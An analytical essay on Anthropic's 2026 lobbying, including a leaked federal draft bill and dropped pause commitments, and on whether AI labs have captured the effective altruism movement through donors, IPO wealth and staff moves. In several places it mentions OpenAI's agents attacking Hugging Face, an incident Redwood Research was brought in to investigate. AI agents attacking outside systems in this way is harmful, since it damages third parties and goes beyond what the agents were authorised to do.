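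Making a sacrifice for safety also differs from accepting a law. When Anthropic blocks biology questions, it loses some customers but keeps control of the rule. Under a statute with audits and a blocking power, someone else can overrule the company. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. A chief executive who is sure that the company is the careful one can sincerely conclude that it needs more freedom than its competitors. The sacrifices on Amodei's list are good evidence that he means what he says about the dangers, but weaker evidence that Anthropic wants anyone to be able to stop it.

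Cases where Anthropic's commercial interest conflicted with its stated aims are better evidence. In some of them, the company followed its stated aims. It accepted annual audits in Illinois and opposed a liability shield there that would have protected its business. It also broke with Google and OpenAI over the stricter evaluations in Massachusetts.

Anthropic did worse when it dropped its commitments to stop. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was discarding the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Khlaaf is not a disappointed ally, since she thinks Anthropic's policies were too concerned with future catastrophes from the start and neglected the harm that chatbots already do. Amodei's defence was that the company needed flexibility.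 This would be reasonable if he thought a promise by one company did little good and wanted a law to bind all of them. But eight months later, Anthropic was circulating a bill under which the government would have found it very hard to stop anyone.

### The draft that Amodei had not read

The leak put Anthropic "on the defensive", Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. By December, Amodei had admitted that Anthropic should not have packaged the language as something that looked like a complete bill, and that the text overrode too much state law. He took responsibility for both mistakes. He said the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

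He also said he had not read the draft, because it was not a major effort to pass a law. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he had spent weeks on SB 1047. By his account, congressional offices had asked for a text, and he told the team to provide one to show that the company was serious. He saw the result as one piece of a long process, less than a first draft of a safety law for 2027.

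This explanation is believable, and it makes it less likely that Amodei deliberately planned to weaken the law. It is still a poor defence of the company. Legislators' offices could have copied the text into a bill without knowing whether Amodei had read it. Anthropic's lobbyists had also presented the text as a translation of the published framework, though it left out some of the framework's strongest parts.

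Amodei nevertheless wrote in the same December reply that there was no difference between what Anthropic advocated to lawmakers and what it published. The draft is a clear exception. He can call it an error of execution, but then he should claim only that the company intended no difference.

The errors Amodei acknowledged to Calvin are also suspicious because most of them made Anthropic look safer or left it less constrained. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei seemed to think that a company moving this fast should expect some mistakes, but honest mistakes should hurt the company as well as help it. The pattern is partly due to selection, since Calvin had no reason to collect mistakes that hurt Anthropic. Hashim also found provisions on security and automated research in the draft that were better than those in the rival FRONTIER Act.

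Political feasibility explains the draft less well than it explains the SB 1047 letter. The FRONTIER Act, which included licensed evaluators and an emergency power, was already before the House. Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and Anthropic may have thought this one would fail. But the company proposed weaker terms on both provisions than six members of Congress had already backed.

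Amodei asked critics not to assume that every disagreement comes from Anthropic's commercial interests, although he admitted that the company was not free of bias. For example, he argued that an agency that must justify itself to a court may work more carefully, and turn out stricter, than one that can block model releases at will. Nobody forces the second agency to be rigorous, he said, so it may approve more than it should.

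This argument has some merit, and Anthropic has more experience than most advocates of how rules affect actual model releases. But Amodei gave no example of an agency that behaved this way, and the closest recent case went differently. When the Commerce Secretary used export controls against Anthropic in June, with little public explanation, the result was abrupt and severe. Amodei's argument also doesn't justify the leaked draft's imminence test or its rule that the judge should give no deference to officials. A law can require an agency to give reasons, as the FRONTIER Act would, without requiring it to prove that a catastrophe is close.

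The next session of Congress should provide better evidence than either list. Amodei promised Bullock that Anthropic would support his five elements, with federal law mainly as a floor, and would back bills or propose amendments depending on how well the bills matched those elements. He also said he would lobby in person at both state and federal level. If he is right about the company, its amendments should sometimes make a bill stricter in ways that cost Anthropic money, and it should keep asking for a strong blocking power when other companies offer to accept a law without one. If Anthropic again settles for less than legislators have already proposed, it will be hard to believe that it did so because stricter rules weren't feasible.

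### What Anthropic owes if it believes its own warnings

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raised a moral objection that would hold even if Amodei had judged every bill correctly. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written as So8res (2026), he started from AI company leaders' own statements that there is a sizable chance superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, and that they continue because they cannot stop the race but think they can run it more safely than their competitors.

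Soares was unsure whether those grounds can justify building something that threatens everyone's life, or whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. But he was sure that people who take on this responsibility also take on a greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances".

Most of Amodei's defence takes as given what a governor will sign or what other companies will tolerate, and looks for the best bill within those limits. Soares thinks a company that fears a catastrophe should put much of its effort into changing those limits, starting by speaking plainly about the danger. He complained that Amodei had failed to do this in September, when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei instead brought up the recent resignation of Jacob Coxon and insisted that Coxon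 was not mainly worried about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately.

One evasive interview proves little about someone who has written several long essays on the dangers of AI. Amodei can also argue that his two essays on the pace of AI development were attempts to change the circumstances. They called for limits that no leading company had proposed in such detail, and the leaders of rival companies endorsed the first essay. But that success also weakens his defence of his earlier positions. If an essay by the head of a leading company can make a slowdown respectable, then what is politically feasible depends partly on what he is willing to ask for in public.

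Soares's standard is hard to apply because nobody does everything in their power, and he doesn't say which failures are excusable. The fourth premise also limits it, since a campaign that alarms people and wins nothing can hurt the next bill. The standard would be more usable if the duty grew with the company's influence. In 2024 a firm of 500 people could reasonably accept Californian politics as they were and bargain for amendments. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and could send a draft bill to congressional offices that had asked for it. It had much more power to change what Congress would consider, so it had much less excuse for sending a text that its chief executive had not read.

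## What it means to say a movement has been captured

Some critics fault the safety advocates as well as Anthropic. They say AI labs have captured effective altruism, so groups set up to restrain the companies now go easy on them. Scholars of regulation use "capture" more strictly than other people, who often apply it to any friendly contact between campaigners and an industry.

### Regulatory capture

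Regulatory capture is the bending of public regulation to serve the regulated industry. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the 1971 paper.

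Stigler thought an industry would usually rather have the government keep out new competitors than pay it a subsidy, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidy. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. He also described how railways used state weight limits against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

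Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from its effects, by looking for who gained. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule benefits someone, so this method will nearly always find a culprit. They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

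1. Say what the public interest requires, clearly enough that someone else could show the account is wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended the change and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Neither a motive nor a boast is enough to meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission because he expected the commission to come around to the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one person with a stake in the matter predicted.

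They add two distinctions that matter for AI law. The first is between capture that creates rules and "corrosive" capture, which weakens them. They list federal preemption of state rules among the recent tools of corrosive capture. The second is between weak and strong capture. A weakly captured regulator still serves the public better than no regulation would, but a strongly captured one does so much harm that the public would be better off abolishing or replacing it.

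### Cultural capture

Older theories of capture assume that officials respond to money or the hope of a better job. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why American bank regulators adopted so many of the banks' positions before the 2008 crash. He argues that an industry can also shape how officials see the world, which he calls cultural capture, and describes three ways this happens.

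People trust those they regard as part of their own group. When staff from a new consumer agency visited a large bank in 2010, an executive mistook an official from the bank's usual regulator for one of them. "No, I'm one of you," the official replied. People also defer to status, even when it is arbitrary. In one experiment, players offered more money to "stars" of a trivia quiz, whom the researchers had in effect picked at random. And people find it harder to act against someone they know. A blogger who was given nothing but cookies at a friendly US Treasury briefing wrote afterwards that he had "been corrupted, a little".

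Kwak expects these pressures to matter most when a question is technical and the evidence is disputed, which describes AI safety well. They can work in either direction, so a lab employee who shares the campaigners' beliefs and friends may move towards their position.

The theory's weakness is that it is very hard to test. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology", since officials may already believe what the industry believes. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them. Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for this difficulty, and would speak of cultural capture only if firms had deliberately set out to change opinion for their own benefit and had harmed the public by doing so.

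### From a regulator to a movement

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis applied the idea to activists in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), which defines movement capture as the process by which private funders use their money to shape the agenda of vulnerable civil rights organisations. Her case is the NAACP, which in its early decades put the fight against lynching and mob violence first. By 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money, and the Garland Fund was the only large donor in prospect. The fund offered the NAACP the biggest donation it had ever received, but tied the money to work on education. After 1930 the NAACP turned to its campaign against segregated schools.

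To trace the change, Francis read roughly 320 sets of the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and counted how often they mentioned racial violence, education, labour and voting. She also compared the NAACP's archive with the fund's. These records are better evidence than a list of who gained, because they show what the NAACP wanted before the money arrived. They can't rule out every other reason for the change, but researchers could study an AI safety group's newsletters and testimony in the same way.

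The Garland Fund had no stake in lynching, so Francis's definition covers a donor who merely has different priorities. In the dispute over effective altruism, movement capture means, more narrowly, bending an advocacy movement's aims or conduct to serve the industry it seeks to restrain. If a donor persuades a group to drop AI work and campaign for malaria nets, that might be capture in Francis's sense, but it would not be capture by the labs unless the donor was acting for them. The distinction is harder to draw when a donor also owns shares in a lab.

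Carpenter and Moss's test needs several changes before it fits a movement, starting with the standard of comparison. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring the public interest from the laws Congress has passed. A movement has no statutes, so the nearest substitutes are each group's stated mission and earlier demands. "Do the most good" is too vague to settle whether a group should support licensing. Its earlier demands are a better guide, provided the group remains free to abandon them for good reasons.

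Critics also have to look beyond official positions. A campaign group can serve a lab by asking for a weaker law, by criticising rival labs more, or by keeping quiet. Donors can shift a movement without changing anyone's mind, by choosing which groups grow. In the late 1960s the Ford Foundation gave its largest civil rights grants to the National Urban League and the NAACP, both moderate organisations. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, a foundation officer described its approach as favouring "rational" and "constructive" programs over "the man in the street".

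Intent is the hardest part to carry over. Effective altruists helped found and finance Anthropic, and many people on the two sides know each other, so ties to the lab could soften a group's stance without anyone at the lab trying to. It makes sense to call this capture too, because the movement loses just as much. But the critic must still show that the ties caused the change, and should accuse a lab of *deliberate* capture only with evidence that it intended the change.

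The distinction between weak and strong capture is easier to apply to a movement. A weakly captured group asks for less than it should but still makes a good law more likely, while a strongly captured group does so much to make the labs look responsible that its cause would be better off without it.

### Four things that look like capture

A **conflict of interest** is a reason to watch someone, and it may lead to capture. Suppose the director of a safety group is married to a lab executive and owns $2 million of the lab's shares. The director has called for outside audits for five years, and this year testifies for an audit bill that the lab opposes. The director should disclose the marriage and the shares, and perhaps let a colleague testify, but the conflict has not changed the group's position.

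Honest agreement is the hardest thing to tell apart from capture. Suppose a researcher who has long campaigned for licensing runs a study of safety tests and finds that they fail to pick out dangerous models. She concludes that licences would be worthless for now and starts to argue for disclosure, which a lab has wanted all along. She also has friends at the lab. If she would have reached the same conclusion without those friends, the lab hasn't captured her. Nobody can observe that directly, but outsiders can check whether her study is sound and whether she also defends positions the lab dislikes.

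Coalition bargaining changes what a group asks for in public without changing what it wants. In a hypothetical state senate, a bill needs 21 votes to pass. It would get 17 if it required audits and 23 if it didn't. A safety group agrees to drop the audits, explains why, and publishes its own audit bill the following week. Critics may think the group gave up too early, but they would have better grounds to suspect capture if it stopped asking for audits altogether, even in places where it had the votes.

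"Bootleggers and Baptists" is the economist Bruce Yandle's name for an alliance between people who want the same rule for different reasons. In his 1983 paper of that name, Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they object to drinking, while bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal liquor when the bars are shut. The AI equivalent might be a group that has campaigned for years for a $50 million annual safety audit and then wins the backing of the largest lab, which knows that its smaller rivals can't afford one. The lab benefits, but it hasn't captured the group, which wanted the audit already. The group would be captured only if the alliance led it to stop asking for rules that hurt the lab, as if the Baptists had stopped asking the sheriff to raid illegal stills.

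### The opposite accusation: that Anthropic captures the state

The charge that labs have softened the movement is easy to confuse with the charge that a lab is using fear of AI to capture regulators. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic's Jack Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025).

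This is Stigler's kind of capture, in which a big company gets rules that keep out small ones. People who say labs softened effective altruism allege something closer to corrosive capture, in which companies escape rules that would otherwise bind them.

By September 2026 the administration had widened its attacks to include the movement itself. Nolan and Forlini report that the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". They describe these attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before those worries lead to legislation. That month, Sacks said fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

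Clark called the 2025 accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei then published a statement that Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) presents as a reply to Sacks, though the statement did not name him. Amodei pointed to SB 53's revenue exemption and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of it to protect startups. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so hurting them would make "no sense".

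The exemption is a good answer to the complaint about startups. The point about customers is weaker, because in Stigler's theory a company wants to keep out competitors, such as a startup that trains its own frontier model, rather than customers, such as a startup that builds an app on Claude. But the disclosure rules Anthropic had backed by then were a very low barrier for any company that could afford to train a frontier model.

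Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation also understates the role of the legislators who wrote the bills and the groups that sponsored them. Anthropic's Clark had publicly criticised one of the main bills, New York's RAISE Act.

Scott Alexander took on the broader theory that AI companies invented the danger. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes three replies:

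- Experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Others have given up large sums to leave the labs and warn the public.
- The companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology at all. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already talking about how to make AI organisations cooperate on safety.
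- A plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

The first two replies are convincing about Anthropic's sincerity. The third is plausible, since a company that describes its product as a possible threat to humanity invites the government to restrict it. None of them rules out that Anthropic sometimes uses a sincere fear to its own advantage. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that Amodei supports only rules that favour Anthropic, such as requiring competitors to do the testing and auditing it already does. This is a more serious version of Sacks's charge. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, Karpf would also have to show that such rules leave the public worse off.

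Even a complete answer to Sacks would not show whether the labs have softened effective altruism. Alexander's evidence shows that the fear of catastrophe is sincere, which the people who allege movement capture already believe. They object that people who hold this fear ask for less than the danger requires because of their ties to the labs. If companies had invented the fear, the labs would have had no independent movement to capture.

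The two charges also need opposite evidence. Sacks has to show that Anthropic caused too much regulation, while the other critics have to show that the labs' influence led to too little. Both could be partly right about the same law, because a statute that required extensive paperwork but no real safeguards would burden new competitors and leave the public in danger.

### The case for movement capture

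The argument that labs have captured effective altruism needs three premises:

1. AI safety groups depend on the labs, or on people who gain from the labs' success, for money, jobs or standing.
2. This dependence changes what the groups say, what they ask for, or which of them survive.
3. The changes favour the labs at the expense of the groups' own aims.

The argument works only if all three premises are true. Someone who gives the first a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance if the earlier ones are true, should give all three together about a 34% chance.

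| Premise | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups depend on the labs | Many would close if donors with a stake in a lab withdrew, and their staff expect to work at labs later | Most have other large donors, and few of their staff move to labs |
| Dependence changes what they say | Groups soften soon after a grant or a job offer, while similar groups without such ties hold firm on the same bill | Groups with ties criticise labs as often and as harshly as groups without them |
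| The changes favour the labs | Groups repeatedly drop the demands that would cost labs most, with no new evidence or votes to explain it | Changes hurt labs about as often as they help, or the groups' reasons hold up when outsiders check them |

The second premise is the hardest to establish, because donors tend to choose groups that already agree with them. If the groups with lab ties are milder, they may have become so because of the money, or they may have been mild before they received it. The order of events helps to separate these explanations, as it did in Francis's study of the NAACP. If the donors picked groups that were already moderate, they may still have shifted the movement as a whole, but it would be wrong to accuse those groups of selling out.

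## The evidence for and against capture

AI safety groups clearly depend on donors whose wealth rises with the value of AI companies. There is much weaker evidence that this has made the groups more lenient toward the labs. Some of the best-known advocates criticized Anthropic more harshly in 2026 than in 2024, when its shares were worth far less.

### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, three of effective altruism's largest donors, invested early in Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's stake no longer matters to the movement because the bankruptcy estate of his exchange, FTX, sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors.

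Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale, according to a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz had also been a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board.

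The transfer was a sacrifice, and it removes the simplest motive for protecting Anthropic, which is personal profit. But if the nonprofit held $5 billion of Anthropic shares and a strict law cut their price by 10%, the nonprofit would have $500 million less to give away. People who believe their grants save lives would therefore have a reason to hope the law fails, even if they want nothing for themselves. Since the couple have not named the nonprofit, outsiders also can't check whether it funds groups that campaign on AI law.

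Moskovitz's statements are evidence against capture. He told the Times that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. The article appeared on the day the shares began trading, when anyone trying to protect their price would have had reason not to say this. Although the stake is strong evidence of a conflict of interest, it is weak evidence that the conflict has influenced anyone.

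Tallinn's case is similar. He led Anthropic's first funding round, and his fund later supported Encode and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), two of the company's sharper critics.

### What the share offering changes

Anthropic's offering on 19 November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with more shares. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) reported the large cost to other shareholders before the offering.

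*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this amount could eventually reach charity. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would supply $80 billion, employees' pledges $23 billion and the matching gifts $53 billion. The founders' pledge is far bigger than the $23 billion, so most of it would be in addition to the $156 billion.

These sums depend heavily on the share price. The stock closed at $97.17 on its first day and fell 13% on its second, so the fund's 847 million shares lost about $10.7 billion in value in one day. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of AI safety, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

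Only part of the new money will go to effective altruist causes, and less to AI safety. Some employees have suggested they will give to organisations in the movement, according to *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). But at least one co-founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children. Charities that fight poverty are also preparing for donations. Even a small share would transform the AI safety field. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. One per cent of that is $400 million, nearly twelve times what Tallinn's fund recommended in its 2025 round.

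Charities have started planning around the money before it arrives. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of the labs is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit that has a $36 million grant from Coefficient and that OpenAI brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

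Stan's argument is stronger about future grants than about Redwood's grants. Coefficient built its giving on Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, which does not depend on Anthropic, though Facebook's owner, Meta, also develops AI. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The coming gifts cannot have paid for what safety groups said about SB 1047 or the leaked draft. They could have influenced the groups only through the hope of receiving them, which is a real motive but very hard to detect.

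Effective altruists have some protection against this. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that the movement had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's fortune showed the danger of doing so. But a hundred donors who all hold Anthropic shares are less independent than they look, because a fall in the share price would shrink all their budgets at once.

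### Anthropic's political donations

Anthropic also pays for political campaigns directly. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, lead the group. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

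The gift to Public First Action deserves more suspicion than most of the money in this dispute, because the donor is the lab itself. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, so comparing his public positions before and after the gift is a useful test of whether it influenced him. In 2025 his organisation called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard. After the gift, he attacked the Great American AI Act for turning the floor of state laws into a ceiling, and his organisation signed the September letter for mandatory audits and a federal floor. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked a month later, would have overridden state laws that Carson wanted to keep.

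This is moderately good evidence against capture. It would be stronger if the money had gone to the same organisation that took those positions. Public First Action might also avoid criticising Anthropic in its advertisements, and a study of those advertisements could check whether it does.

The donation has probably strengthened the safety campaign for now, because candidates who support AI regulation would otherwise have had less help against a very rich opponent. But a campaign that relies on one lab's money to fight the others may find it hard to oppose that lab later.

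### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which had asked for some of the strictest rules of any EA-funded group, closed in 2025 after its usual EA donors declined to keep funding it. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that the movement's funders had neglected direct advocacy in favour of research, leaving too few people to press Congress to adopt good policy ideas.

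Donors who wanted to protect Anthropic might well have stopped funding a group like CAIP, but there are also ordinary explanations. CAIP's former staff member partly blamed the group's management. Its 2024 model act had also given opponents easy targets, so even a donor who wanted strict laws could have thought CAIP was hurting the cause. American tax law also restricts private foundations' spending on lobbying, which makes research easier to fund.

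Tallinn's other grants help decide between these explanations. In 2025 his fund supported both Encode and CAIS's lobbying arm, so it had not given up on lobbying. The fund also supported the AI Futures Project, which employs CAIP's founder, Thomas Larsen, and wants the United States to pause first. A donor trying to shield Anthropic from tough demands would have had good reason not to fund that project.

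But the AI Futures Project mainly makes forecasts, and it received more than the two lobbying groups combined. That fits Green-Lowe's complaint fairly well. CAIP's closure is fair evidence that EA donors undervalued advocacy, but weak evidence that they did so to help the labs. The labs may have benefited anyway, since Washington lost a group that had drafted a complete licensing law.

### Moves between funders, campaigners and labs

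Some of the best-known people in EA grantmaking now work at Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined in January 2025. Carlsmith, who led Open Philanthropy's research team on AI risk, joined that November to help design Claude's character. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group behind SB 53, has also joined, though he came from a foreign-policy think tank.

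Carlsmith was still worried about AI when he changed jobs. He put the chance that it destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He took the job because he thought he could still do useful work inside the company. His case shows why job moves are poor evidence of changed beliefs. Such moves can still weaken outside scrutiny, and in this case Open Philanthropy lost someone whose job had been to ask whether AI was dangerous. Carlsmith also sent his post about the move to both organisations' communications staff before he published it. This was ordinary courtesy, but few people write quite as freely about an employer when its press office will read the draft.

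The conflict of interest also depends on the type of job. A researcher who makes Claude harder to misuse serves both Anthropic and the public, so there may be little conflict. A lobbyist has to argue for the company's position on a bill even when the campaigners' position is better. Safety groups should therefore worry more about losing policy staff to a lab's lobbying team than about losing engineers to its safety team.

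People have also left the labs. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. A few days later, in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained why he had left for METR, an independent group that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. He wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck.

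A few famous cases don't show how common either move is. Measuring that would require tracking everyone who worked at the EA-funded groups in, say, 2022 and recording where they worked four years later. The known moves do show that a job at Anthropic is a respectable next step for people in the movement, which gives junior staff who hope to work there a reason to be polite about the company.

### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

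On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) made that appeal to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He argued that the companies' safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of releasing the next model.

Bengio conceded that people have real reasons to stay at AI labs, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought people could fool themselves about those reasons, as he once had. For years he minimised his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. This resembles the cultural capture that James Kwak described in bank regulators, except that it took neither money nor industry pressure to sway Bengio. His account is unusually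 frank, but it concerns one scientist's past, and he was not an effective altruist working at a lab.

He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race will happen and "put their head down". If Coxon is right, many employees stay quiet about dangers they take seriously. But some do speak out, as more than 100 current and former lab employees did in 2024 when they publicly supported SB 1047.

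Bengio has an interest in the matter because he wants to hire lab employees. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that it lacks time and "people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn were among its first backers, so donors who had invested in Anthropic helped build an organisation that now tries to recruit from the labs.

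Whether safety-minded staff should follow Bengio's advice depends on who would replace them. If a lab filled their jobs with equally careful people, it would lose little and LawZero would gain. If it hired people who cared less, its models might become more dangerous before LawZero had an alternative to offer. Bengio thinks the AI race is the larger danger and that staff who stay contribute to it.

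### What the groups asked for and said

Funding and employment ties can show that safety groups depend on people with an interest in the labs. To show that this dependence affected what the groups did, critics need to find groups that asked for less regulation or criticised the labs less because of it.

| Group | Known support from investors in Anthropic | A strict measure it backed | Its response to Anthropic in 2026 |
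|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS and its lobbying arm | Open Philanthropy until about the end of 2024, and Tallinn | SB 1047 | Organised a statement that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" |
| Encode | Tallinn | SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act | Attacked the draft bill |
| AI Futures Project | Tallinn | An early national pause | Welcomed most of Amodei's plan but thought it too weak |
| LawAI | Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, up to 2022 | Strong federal rules if state laws give way | Attacked the draft bill |

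The sponsorship of SB 1047 is the best evidence that these ties did not control what the groups asked for. CAIS's lobbying arm helped write and promote a bill that Anthropic wanted to weaken, while Open Philanthropy's last grant was still partly funding CAIS. Open Philanthropy was not ending its support to punish CAIS for the bill, because it had announced the grant as an exit grant in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

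A critic could reply that CAIS attacked Anthropic most harshly in 2026, once it no longer had that money. The timing fits the idea that CAIS had been holding back, but it fits equally well with CAIS reacting to new events. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. CAIS objected to Anthropic's decision soon after it happened. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, in the CAIS newsletter, warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development leads companies to loosen them further. The AI Now Institute, which does not share the movement's focus on future catastrophes, also attacked the decision.

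The leaked draft bill, which Politico published on Friday 16 October, provides a second test. By Monday, Hashim had quoted criticism of it from Nathan Calvin of Encode and Charlie Bullock of LawAI. Hashim, whose outlet Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient, wrote that the draft looked like Anthropic's business interests "winning out over its purported safety concerns". Mowshowitz judged the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. The criticism had some effect, since Anthropic promised within days to revise the draft's language on state law.

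Others close to the movement were harsher about Anthropic as a whole. On the day of the share offering, Nate Soares, writing as So8res, called the company's communications "slimy". Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has received money from both Open Philanthropy and Tallinn.

This is strong evidence that EA-funded advocates can criticise Anthropic in public, but weaker evidence that their funding has no effect on them, because attacking an unpopular draft along with everyone else carries little risk. CAIS had given a better sign of independence two years earlier, when it sponsored a bill against the wishes of a lab that its donors partly owned.

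The strongest evidence that safety advocates softened their position is Encode's move from sponsoring SB 1047 to sponsoring SB 53, a weaker bill much closer to what Anthropic wanted. But Economic Security California Action, which is outside the effective-altruist movement and lacks Encode's ties, also sponsored both bills. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 explains why both groups accepted the weaker bill.

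The groups also kept their earlier demands afterwards. Encode supported the stronger version of the RAISE Act, and in September 2026 it joined CAIS's lobbying arm in asking Congress to require independent audits. A captured group would more likely have stopped mentioning audits once Anthropic endorsed a law without them.

LawAI's position on federal law is harder to classify. Bullock's willingness to trade state laws for strong federal ones is close to Anthropic's published position, and he opposed the Great American AI Act much less bluntly than consumer groups with no ties to effective altruism did. But those groups mostly care about subjects such as biased hiring software, on which the act offered nothing in return. Bullock cares about catastrophe, for which the act offered audits. He still judged the act harmful on balance, which is not the conclusion that would have suited a company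 looking for lighter rules.

### Connor Williams's argument

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists have become too friendly with AI companies and too willing to let AI systems take over the future. He wants "humanists" to lead instead.

Only the complaint about effective altruists' closeness to the labs is a charge of capture. Some effective altruists think that AI systems might one day deserve moral concern, or even a large role in the future. People who find that alarming have a reason to distrust the movement whether or not it has ties to the labs. They object to what these effective altruists sincerely believe, so cutting the financial ties would not satisfy them.

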